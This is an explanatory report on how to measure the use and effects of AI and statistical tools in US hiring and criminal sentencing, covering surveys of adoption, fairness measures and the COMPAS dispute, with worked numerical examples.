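# Measuring how AI is used in hiring and criminal sentencing, and why monitoring after deployment matters

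## How AI enters hiring and sentencing, and what has to be measured

Employers use software to sort job applicants, often before any person looks at an application. Courts in much of the United States use statistical estimates of reoffending when they sentence people. A *hiring tool* is software that scores, ranks, filters or interviews applicants. A *risk score* is a number or category, computed from a person's record and traits, that estimates how likely the person is to reoffend or miss a court date. A *vendor* is an organisation that makes or sells either kind of tool, and a *deployer* is an employer, court or agency that uses one on real people.

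In both hiring and sentencing, a person usually makes the final decision, so examining a tool alone can't show its effects. A score that every judge ignores changes no sentences, however good or bad it is. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who studied court reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, wrote that the effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". The effects of hiring tools likewise depend on how recruiters use them.

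### A job application

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, follows a hypothetical attempt to hire a senior engineer who builds search systems. Suppose a well-qualified woman wants that job.

Software can affect a candidate's chances before she has heard of the job. Job platforms use algorithms to choose who sees an advertisement, and Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an older survey of the field, notes that these can work against young women when the jobs are in science and engineering. Recruiters also search for candidates on sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed, a step called sourcing. A search returns a limited pool, which may leave her out if her current job title is unusual. Zhao and Wei point out that even a perfect ranking later cannot recover a qualified person whom the search missed.

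If she does apply, software sorts her résumé into fields, applies the employer's filters and ranks the remaining applicants. A bad scan can garble a line of her work history. The filter may require experience with several languages when the employer only preferred it. If her résumé doesn't mention a work permit, the filter may treat the missing entry as a "no". Any of these errors can end her application, and she would receive the same polite rejection email in each case.

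The applicant may then take an online test or do an automated interview, in which she answers questions on camera while software transcribes her speech and scores the transcript. Speech recognition has shown clear biases against African Americans, according to Brookings. Some vendors have also analysed applicants' faces.

A recruiter then opens a list of applicants. The tool may attach a *recommendation* to each name, meaning an action such as "interview this applicant", and a recruiter who does something else makes an *override*. But much of the tool's influence doesn't involve overrides. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 names has turned down the other 380 people without considering them, and none of those rejections would appear in a log of overrides.

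The software's authority also varies. Zhao and Wei distinguish tools that may only observe, tools that recommend, tools that prepare an action for a person to approve, and tools that carry out the action. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that a tool can safely make the final hiring decision. But a filter that removes an applicant before the shortlist has already made the final decision about that person.

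### A criminal sentence

Virginia is a useful example because it keeps unusually good records of sentencing. When a court there convicts a man of felony theft, a probation officer may write a pre-sentence report on his criminal record, work and family. A probation officer or prosecutor also fills in the state's guideline worksheets, and since July 2018 they have done this through a web application. The points on the worksheets lead to a recommended sentence. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the guidelines cover about 95% of felony sentencings.

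Theft is a property offence, so the official also completes the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which Virginia uses in drug and property cases to determine who is eligible for an alternative sentence. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* describes state files that keep both the scoring factors and the resulting recommendation. The judge must state in court that the guideline forms have been reviewed, then passes sentence, and may depart from the recommendation. Afterwards the judge signs the worksheets and the court clerk sends them to the Commission.

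Software does little in this chain beyond helping officials complete and circulate the forms. People supply the facts and can get them wrong, and the Commission's training seminars teach defence lawyers enough to challenge a worksheet's accuracy.

Courts and agencies may use risk scores in bail and parole decisions as well as in sentencing, and studies of the three are easy to confuse. A *bail* decision comes before trial, when the law still presumes the defendant innocent, and depends on whether he will return to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime. *Sentencing* follows conviction and involves punishment as well as risk. *Parole* releases a prisoner before the sentence ends. Virginia abolished discretionary parole in 1995, so the judge's sentence matters more there. Most felons in the state serve at least 85% of the term ordered, though some nonviolent ones can reduce that to 67%.

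The outcomes also differ. Virginia's study of pretrial release follows defendants for at least 15 months, while research on the state's sentencing score has counted new felony convictions within three years of release. A score that predicts one outcome well may predict the other poorly.

In the United States, a *jail* is a local institution for people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, generally up to a year, and a *prison* is a state or federal institution for people serving longer ones. "Incarceration" in a study can mean either, so a tool that moved hundreds of people from prison to jail could leave the incarceration rate unchanged.

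### Point scales and chat models

Most sentencing tools are simple point scales. An official answers a fixed list of questions about things like age and earlier convictions, each answer is worth a set number of points, and the total is the score. Some of these scales are over twenty years old. Virginia was already scoring offenders in fiscal year 2003, and it switched to a different tool after fiscal 2013.

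The simplicity seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. In the *Online Appendix* to their study of Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compared the state's original point scale with a random forest, a machine-learning method that pools the predictions of many decision trees (1,000 in this case). The forest used far more information, including exact age, a fuller criminal history and race. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The forest reached 0.591 and the point scale 0.579. Both figures are low, which Stevenson and Doleac attribute to the sample. Everyone in it had committed a low-level nonviolent offence, so it lacked the easy comparisons that raise other tools' figures.

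Chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are recent and work quite differently. A chat model is a large language model, software trained on a vast amount of text to write a reply to whatever the user types. It has no fixed list of questions or table of points. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input. Two judges who described the same defendant to a chat model could get different answers, and so could one judge who asked twice.

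Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, place simple algorithms and language models on one continuum. That seems right from the defendant's side, because in either case the defence needs to know what data the system used and how it reached its answer. But the two differ greatly in how easily their past use can be measured, since anyone with the scoring form and the facts of an old case can recompute a point score, while nobody can reconstruct a chat with a language model that wasn't saved.

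Hiring tools range from keyword filters to language models, which Zhao and Wei say have been used in recruitment since 2023. "AI in hiring" and "AI in sentencing" therefore often refer to quite different kinds of software.

### What would count as harm

The most obvious harm is a wrong outcome, such as when an employer rejects someone who would have done the job well or a judge confines someone who would not have reoffended. This is nearly impossible to establish in a single case, since the rejected applicant never does the job, so only rates across many people are informative. The opposite mistakes also have victims, most clearly when a person whom a court released commits a violent crime.

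A tool's mistakes may also affect one group more than another, even when its overall accuracy looks good.

Even a correct decision can do another kind of harm if nobody can explain or contest it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Moore and colleagues, in an opinion piece, compare an opaque system in court to a witness whom the defendant cannot cross-examine. Their argument doesn't depend on data, because a defendant who can't see that an official entered the wrong number of prior convictions can't get the error corrected.

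Deciding without AI is not a safe default either. Brookings cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. A fair evaluation compares a tool with what the same recruiters or judges did without it.

### Four quantities

Whether a tool does any of this harm depends on four quantities, and evidence about one seldom settles another.

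*Presence* is whether the deployer used a tool in the decision at all. Applicants rarely know, and an employer may own software with a ranking feature that its recruiters never switch on.

*Output* is the score, rank or recommendation a tool produces. Researchers with access to a tool can study its output without a deployer's help. Even an accurate estimate can mislead if the vendor presents it as a label. Moore and colleagues report that mock jurors who saw labels like "high risk" greatly overestimated the probabilities behind them.

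*Use* is what people do with the output, including how far down the list a recruiter reads, how often a judge overrides the recommendation, and in whose favour. Frequent agreement with a tool doesn't show that it influenced decisions. By the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's count, judges agreed with the guideline recommendation over 75% of the time across more than half a million felony cases. That figure covers the guidelines as a whole, not the risk score in particular, and it includes cases where the judge would have passed the same sentence without a worksheet. Measuring influence requires comparing decisions made with and without the tool.

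*Result* is what happens to the people judged: whether they get the job and keep it, whether they go to prison, and whether they reoffend. Researchers can observe whether someone keeps a job or reoffends only if that person was hired or released, a problem called *selective labels*. An employer can check how well its recruits did, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done, even though the tool may have misjudged them.

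### Measures of unequal treatment

Several standard measures compare groups. In hiring, the basic one is the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants who pass to the next stage. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for the women it is 40%/50%, or 0.8.

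Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.8, so it does not meet the threshold of "less than four-fifths" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give a clearer example in which 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants succeed, for a ratio of 0.74.

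The ratio is probably popular largely because it is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for who was qualified. It is also unstable in small samples. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.8, but with one fewer woman it falls to 0.6. The ratio also depends on which stages of the process are measured. If 50 men and 40 women from equally large applicant pools reach an interview, and 25 of the men and 16 of the women pass it, the ratio is 0.8 at each stage but 0.64 from application to offer. Each stage then satisfies the four-fifths rule, while the process as a whole fails it.

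The rule's legal basis is weakening. It is part of federal guidelines from 1978, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded were unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). The office reasoned that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so push them to decide by race to avoid liability. OPM, the government's personnel office, has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, final action was planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had been issued when its article was written. Impact ratios can still be calculated whatever happens to the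 rule, and New York City requires them for some hiring tools under its own law.

Risk scores require other measures, because courts can eventually observe whether the people they released reoffended. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders who were rated high risk. *Calibration* means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. Equal false positive rates across groups and calibration both seem fair, but a tool can have one without the other.

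In an invented example, a tool rates the risk of reoffending for two groups of 100 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it rates high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it rates low risk, so the tool is perfectly calibrated. It rates 60 people high risk in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 | 20 |
| of whom did not reoffend | 24 | 8 |
| Rated low risk | 40 | 80 |
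| of whom did not reoffend | 32 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 24/56 = 43% | 8/72 = 11% |

A harmless person in group A is almost four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as a harmless person in group B. The vendor could still truthfully call the tool calibrated, so any claim that a score is "fair" or "biased" needs to name the measure it uses.

### Before and after release

*Pre-release testing* means checking a tool before anyone uses it for real decisions. *Post-deployment monitoring* means continuing to measure the tool's outputs, how people use it, and the results while it is in service. Rao and colleagues start the post-deployment period when a system goes into "at least partial working operation", so a pilot on real applicants counts. Their report deals mainly with systems that generate text or images, though they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

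Before release, a vendor can run stored résumés through a hiring tool and compute impact ratios, or check a risk score's calibration against old court records. But it cannot observe how the deployer's recruiters or judges will respond to the tool, because they have not seen it yet.

A risk score can become less accurate even when nobody alters the tool. Moore and colleagues give the example of a county that starts new diversion programmes, which steer defendants away from the usual court process and may lower the risk that some of them pose. A score built on earlier data will then overestimate those defendants' risk. The same score may also show racial bias in one city but not in another, because policing and populations differ. Moore and colleagues want periodic audits in every jurisdiction that uses such a tool, and cite California, which requires one every three years for risk tools used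 at the bail stage.

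## Surveys and registers: how much AI is used

The simplest way to find out whether courts and employers use AI is to ask them. Researchers have also tried to list the tools in use without relying on people's memory. Both methods measure only whether AI is used, and even that is hard to establish. Recent estimates of the share of employers using AI in hiring range from under 10% to almost 90%, depending on who answers and what counts as use.

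### Federal judges

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed US federal judges in December 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). They compiled a list of 1,738 active judges, drew a random sample of 502 and emailed each a five-minute questionnaire. Only 112 (22%) replied.

The questionnaire listed twelve products, and judges reported how often they used each one at work. Six were general chat models such as ChatGPT, and six were made for lawyers, such as the AI features of the legal database Westlaw. About 62% of the judges had used at least one of the twelve, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%.

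The researchers' university announced these results under the headline *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. In the survey, 62% of the judges reported using a listed AI product. But when asked what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", which puts the share of users at 49%. Fifteen of the judges who ticked that answer had just reported using one of the listed products, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these fifteen made a mistake or used AI too seldom to think of it.

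Non-response is a bigger problem. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 9 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, and 390 of the 502 judges never answered. The share of AI users in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those 390 used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the judges who replied may have been unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it, and nobody knows which.

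The survey did not ask about sentencing or risk scores. The closest options in its list of purposes for using AI were "inform decisions", which five judges chose, and "make decisions", which two chose. These could be decisions of any kind, including a ruling on a deadline. Many of the respondents don't sentence anyone. Thirty-one were bankruptcy judges, who had the highest response rate, and six sat on courts of appeals. Forty-three were district judges, who sentence people for federal felonies. Of these, 47% had never used any of the products, and about six used one weekly or more.

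State courts pass most US sentences, and a federal survey reveals little about them. Jaitley and colleagues point out that states differ in their AI rules and in their courts' tools and funding. The survey's list of products would also miss the software that matters most at sentencing. A Virginia judge who reads a risk score every week could truthfully answer "never" to all twelve items, because the score comes from a worksheet rather than a chat model or legal database. A state's court forms are a better guide to whether its courts have point scales than a survey of judges about AI.

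Judges also answered for their staff, and 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. Some wrote that they didn't know what their staff did. One judge used no AI tools but received findings from a spouse who did.

### Employers

The US Census Bureau runs the largest survey of employers, and from November 2025 to February 2026 it added detailed questions about AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI. The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, including human resources (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*).

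The published summary gives no figure for human resources. Among firms that used AI, the three most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Human resources is not among them, so at most 41% of the firms that used AI, or about 7% of all firms, used AI for human resources. The share that used it to hire must be lower still, because hiring is only part of human resources.

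That figure is low partly because most firms are small. A shop with three staff counts as much as a company with 30,000, and the shop may not hire anybody all year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also gives a share weighted by employment, which raises the estimate of overall AI use from 18% to 32%. The wording of the question also affects the figure. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", then changed this to "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A factory that used AI only to sort job applicants could fairly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

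People who work in human resources report more use. SHRM, their professional association in the United States, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In that survey, 39% of organisations used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. Common uses included reading résumés into a database, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the 27% does not measure how many organisations let software rank people. SHRM did not weight the answers to match the wider economy, and its report gives two totals for respondents, 1,908 and 1,722.

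Surveys of hiring managers produce the highest figures, and they are often run by companies that sell to applicants or employers. In Resume Genius' *Hiring Trends Report 2026* (2026), 87% of hiring managers said their company used AI in at least one part of recruitment. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* puts the figure for "hiring decisions" at 73%. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* describes the sample as 1,000 US hiring managers. Hirevue, which sells interview software, surveyed more than 3,100 hiring managers worldwide. According to its *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026), 77% of human resources teams use AI weekly or daily.

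| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | Census Bureau | US firms of all sizes | AI in any business function | 18% |
| SHRM | Professional association | Human resources staff | AI in recruiting | 27% |
| MyPerfectResume | Seller of résumé tools | US hiring managers | AI in hiring decisions | 73% |
| Hirevue | Vendor of hiring tools | Hiring managers worldwide | Weekly or daily use by the team | 77% |
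| Resume Genius | Seller of résumé tools | Hiring managers | AI in any part of recruitment | 87% |

Much of the gap arises because surveys of hiring managers lean towards large employers. A company with 200 hiring managers has 200 chances to appear in such a survey, while a café has one. Broad wording also widens the gap, since "any part of recruitment" includes writing job descriptions with a chat model, which 46% of Resume Genius' respondents reported doing.

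Estimates differ even on the narrower question of how much AI is used to screen résumés. Resume Genius puts the figure at 58%, up from 35% a year earlier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a figure of about 20% from TopResume, another company in the résumé business.

The surveys' results differ even more on automatic rejection, which matters most to applicants. MyPerfectResume reports that 65% of hiring managers say AI rejects applicants before a person sees them. In the survey behind CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review. Another 19% said it screened out some candidates using rules that humans had set. Respondents to both surveys could be describing the same software. If a system drops everyone without a nursing licence, a manager might agree that it rejects people automatically but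 deny that human review is limited, because a person wrote the rule.

SHRM's 27% is probably the most useful of these figures for employers big enough to have human resources staff. It covers recruiting specifically, and SHRM has less reason to exaggerate than a vendor, although it sells AI training. A typical applicant's chance of encountering an AI hiring tool is higher than 27%, because large employers use AI more and attract more applications. Outsiders can rarely check an employer's survey answers, particularly if the employer publishes no audit of its tools.

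### The Fortune 500 figure

Articles about hiring often repeat that 98% or 99% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use software to screen applicants. Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, made the claim at a public hearing in January 2023. GBH's *AI can lead to employment discrimination* (2023) reported the claim as 83% of employers and 99% of the Fortune 500 using "some form of automated tool" in hiring. In the CHRO Association's *EEOC Hearing Focuses on AI Discrimination*, the quotation begins "By some estimates" and refers to tools that "screen or rank" candidates. SHRM's report on the same hearing, *EEOC Solicits Recommendations to Curb AI-Driven Discrimination*, cited a 2022 survey in which nearly one in four organisations used automation or AI in human resources.

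Neither account of Burrows' remarks gives the source of the 99%. The closest match is a count in Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026). Jobscan, which sells résumé tools to job seekers, checks the careers pages of all 500 companies to identify which applicant tracking system each one uses. An applicant tracking system is a database that an employer uses to store applications and follow them from stage to stage. Jobscan detected one at 98.2% of the companies in 2018, 98.8% in 2019 and 97.4% in 2026.

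Jobscan did not contact the companies, and it could not tell from their careers pages whether they rank or filter applicants. It counts a company that uses its system only to store applications the same as one that automatically rejects half its applicants. The figure has also barely changed since 2018, before employers had chat models, so it can't measure the recent spread of AI.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. George Washington University's careers page *Jobscan* cites the 2018 count under its original title, which said only that the companies "Use Applicant Tracking Systems". The University at Buffalo's careers page *ATS-Friendly Résumés* credits Jobscan for the statement that 98% of the Fortune 500 use such systems "to review and screen résumés". It adds that software, "not a person", does the initial screening. Jobscan's count did not measure whether software did the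 screening.

Even so, large employers may well screen applicants with software. Jobscan quotes a 2021 Harvard Business School survey in which more than 90% of employers initially filtered or ranked candidates by criteria such as credentials and years of experience. A witness whose testimony the EEOC published had informally surveyed the top twenty private employers in the Fortune 500 and found that all of them used automated hiring systems. Both surveys are better evidence of screening than the count of databases, but neither separates language models that score résumés from much simpler tools, such as a filter on years of experience.

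### Inventories, registers and usage records

An inventory lists tools instead of surveying users. For *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) searched public sources and interviewed 16 people. They found 58 AI tools, a third of them in regular use and the rest mostly on trial or experimental. The great majority serve the police. The researchers linked 43 tools to criminal investigation, 44 to community policing and the management of known offenders, six to prison and parole, six to probation and none to sentencing. They counted a tool more than once if it served several stages.

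English judges may still have some statistical help when sentencing, despite the count of zero. Taka and colleagues counted only tools that use machine learning, so they would have left out simple point scales. A probation officer's risk score could also reach a judge in a pre-sentence report, and the map would show the tool that produced it under probation.

They suggest that the small numbers near the courts may reflect greater caution there. The numbers may equally reflect whom they interviewed, since nine of the 16 were police officers and only two were legal practitioners. They call the map incomplete, and some people they approached refused or ignored the invitation.

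A list of US states that use risk scores at sentencing would be a crude measure of AI use, because an entry for Virginia, for example, would not show which cases the score covers or whether judges follow it. A public register of government algorithms could cover courts and public agencies but would leave out private employers, who do most of the hiring.

AI companies could in principle measure use without asking anyone, because every conversation with a chat model passes through their servers, but hiring and court work would be hard to identify. A request to compare a résumé with a job description might come from a recruiter or from an applicant who wants to improve the résumé. A judge's question about precedent looks much like a lawyer's. Even a correctly labelled conversation would end before the interview or sentencing, so the company would not see what the user did with the model's answer.

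### Recruiters' accounts of their own control

Interviews can show in more detail how people use a tool. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters for about an hour each between September and December 2025. They chose people who already used generative AI (models that produce text or other content), so the study can't show how common such use is. Where they could, they had each recruiter go through a recent hire step by step, which is more informative than asking for a general opinion of AI.

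The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they made the decisions themselves. One director of recruitment said his team did not use AI for any "real decisions in hiring". He also said that Gemini, Google's chat model, transcribed his team's conversation with a hiring manager about a new job. AI then helped to turn that conversation into interview questions and a rubric for marking the answers, which needed little editing. AI therefore influenced how candidates were assessed, although a person still chose whom to hire.

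Other recruiters had delegated more to AI. A senior specialist used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to interview. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it. Another recruiter, who screened candidates with her office's internal tool, saw no need to double-check the candidates it filtered out. Someone else put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript.

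Surati and colleagues call the software an "invisible architect" because it shapes the questions and information people later use to make a decision. That describes the director's interview rubric well, but it seems too mild for the screening agent, because a recruiter who forwards the approved 15% without looking has also let the software reject most of the other applicants.

AI also affected decisions indirectly. Several recruiters had become suspicious of résumés that matched a job description too closely, because they assumed a chat model had written them. One treated bold type as a warning sign. Because they had more applications and trusted them less, some recruiters fell back on "gut instinct" and on whether a person would suit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues worry that this lets in the bias many of these recruiters hoped AI would remove.

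Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people to find 19 of their participants, and those who agreed may have had more to say about AI than most. The researchers relied on what recruiters told them and did not observe the work or compare hires made with and without AI. The interviews make it plausible that the software changed who got a job but can't show that it did.

They do expose a weakness in the employer surveys. If a survey had asked the director who made no "real decisions" with AI whether he used it in hiring decisions, he might well have sincerely answered no, even though AI had helped write his interview rubric. The specialist with the screening agent, also answering sincerely, would presumably have said yes and might have added that a human remained in control.

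Self-reports can show roughly where AI tools are present, but not what effect they have. Measuring how much people rely on the tools requires a record of what they did, such as a log of which applications a recruiter opened. Many employers probably don't know the effect themselves. In SHRM's survey, 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

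## Theory: why tests before release can miss a tool's effects

A vendor can test a tool before selling it by running it on old cases and comparing the scores with what later happened. This is called backtesting. It works for software, but D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that it doesn't work for the people who use the software. If a judge saw a score before deciding a case, nobody can go back and find out what she would have decided without it.

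A tool can do well in tests and still not benefit the people it is used on, for five reasons: missing outcome data, the deployer's choice of cutoff, the way judges and recruiters react to the tool, changes in the people they assess, and the use of the same tool by many employers.

### Missing outcomes

*The Selective Labels Problem* named the problem of selective labels, using bail as its example. Old bail records are useful for testing a tool that is stricter than the judges but of little use for testing a more lenient one, because nobody saw how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. D'Amour ran into the same problem while advising a small-loans company. The company could check whether borrowers repaid when a loan officer had approved them and the software would have refused them. It couldn't do this for applicants the software would have approved but the officer had refused,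 because they never received loans.

Suppose, as an invented example, that judges handled 1,000 bail cases and released 700 people, of whom 140 missed court, a failure rate of 20%. A new tool would also release 700 people, but only 600 of them are people the judges released, and 90 of those 600 missed court. The judges jailed the other 100, so the records can't show whether they would have come back to court. If all 100 would have, the tool's failure rate is 90/700, or 13%, much better than the judges'. If none would have, it is 190/700, or 27%, much worse than the judges'.

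That range is wider when the tool would release more of the people the judges jailed. So the test can be fairly precise only for a tool that mostly agrees with the judges, but the tools worth buying are those that would change many decisions.

Analysts often fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. But a judge may have jailed a man for a reason that isn't in the data, such as hearing him threaten a witness. When judges act on unrecorded information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results. To get a single figure, it assumes that such information makes no difference once the recorded facts are known, and that every type of defendant had some chance of release.

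Selective labels can lead hiring software to favor the group that a biased manager discriminated against, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) explains. Suppose the manager hires white applicants whom she rates at 6 out of 10 or better but requires an 8 from Black applicants. The Black employees she hires will then be more productive on average than the white ones. Software that learns from her employees' records will predict higher productivity for Black applicants and recommend more of them, and the more biased she was, the stronger this effect will be. This result depends on an unbiased measure of productivity. If the software learns from performance reviews that the same manager wrote, it could reproduce her bias.

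### The COMPAS dispute

Even with complete outcome data, a vendor has to decide what counts as passing the test. The best-known argument about this concerns COMPAS, a risk score from Northpointe. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people who had been scored at that stage. These are bail data, although people often cite them in arguments about sentencing. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It then looked for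 new arrests within two years. These are its counts for the defendants it could follow that long:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
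| Share of medium or high scorers who reoffended | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

ProPublica based its case on false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. The opposite error, a low score for someone who went on to reoffend, was more common for white reoffenders (48%) than for Black reoffenders (28%).

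Northpointe based its defence on the last row. According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), the company argued for *predictive parity*, which means that people rated high-risk reoffend at about the same rate whatever their group. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, checked calibration at each score and found that COMPAS passed that test too. Many later accounts call both properties "calibration". A calibrated score with only two categories always has predictive parity, but one on a ten-point scale may not.

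ProPublica answered that these measures suit Northpointe's customers, who are mainly judges, but that the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classified see things differently. That is a fair description of the disagreement, because a judge wants to know how likely a person with a high score is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway.

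Chouldechova then proved that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides. Her formula uses four quantities. The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

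This follows from counting. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

A tool could have the same PPV (60%) and FNR (40%) in two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 40%.

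- In group A, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. A PPV of 60% means it also flags 200 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%.
- In group B, 400 people reoffend and the tool flags 240 of them, along with 160 people who don't reoffend. The false positive rate is 160/600, or 27%.

The vendor could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% and keep the PPV at 60%, but only by flagging so many more people in group B that the tool misses 10% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. The two groups would then have equal false positive rates but different false negative rates.

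Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities rather than two categories, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required the scores to be calibrated in each group, and the average score to be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and among people who don't. A tool can meet all these requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

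This follows from a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people who reoffend, and y the average score of people who don't, with x and y the same in both groups. A group's overall average score is then p·x + (1 − p)·y, which must equal p if the score is calibrated. A group with a base rate of 0.5 gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so x + y = 1. A group with a base rate of 0.4 gives 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4. The only solution to both is x = 1 and y = 0, which means everyone who reoffends scored 100% and everyone else scored zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting all three fairness conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The same limits apply to a panel of judges who estimate risk without software.

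In Broward County the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed, a tool with predictive parity had to have some imbalance in its error rates, though the proof doesn't establish that the imbalance had to be as large as 45% against 23%. Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right. Which error rate matters more is a moral question, and a vendor that reports only one of them makes that judgment for the deployer.

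The base rates may be inaccurate because they count arrests rather than crimes. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that rearrest can be a poor stand-in for reoffending where police watch some people more closely than others. If police did this in Broward County, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. ProPublica also made a mistake in building its two-year dataset that left too large a share of reoffenders in it. Correcting this mistake, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) does, lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values in the last row of the table but has little effect on the false positive rates.

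### The deployer's cutoff

ProPublica's critics also objected that it had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low. Chouldechova checked a much higher cutoff and found that a significant imbalance remained. When ProPublica used the same scores but counted only Northpointe's "high" category as high risk, Black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be classified that way, a larger ratio than with the lower cutoff.

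The deployer usually sets that cutoff, and a sensible choice depends on values that the vendor can't know. Chouldechova cites estimates that releasing someone who reoffends is from 2.6 to 15 or more times as harmful as wrongly treating a harmless person as dangerous. If the ratio is k, a court that wants to minimise total harm should act against anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + k). The cutoff is then 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15, so two courts with the same tool and the same goal could treat very different numbers of people as high-risk.

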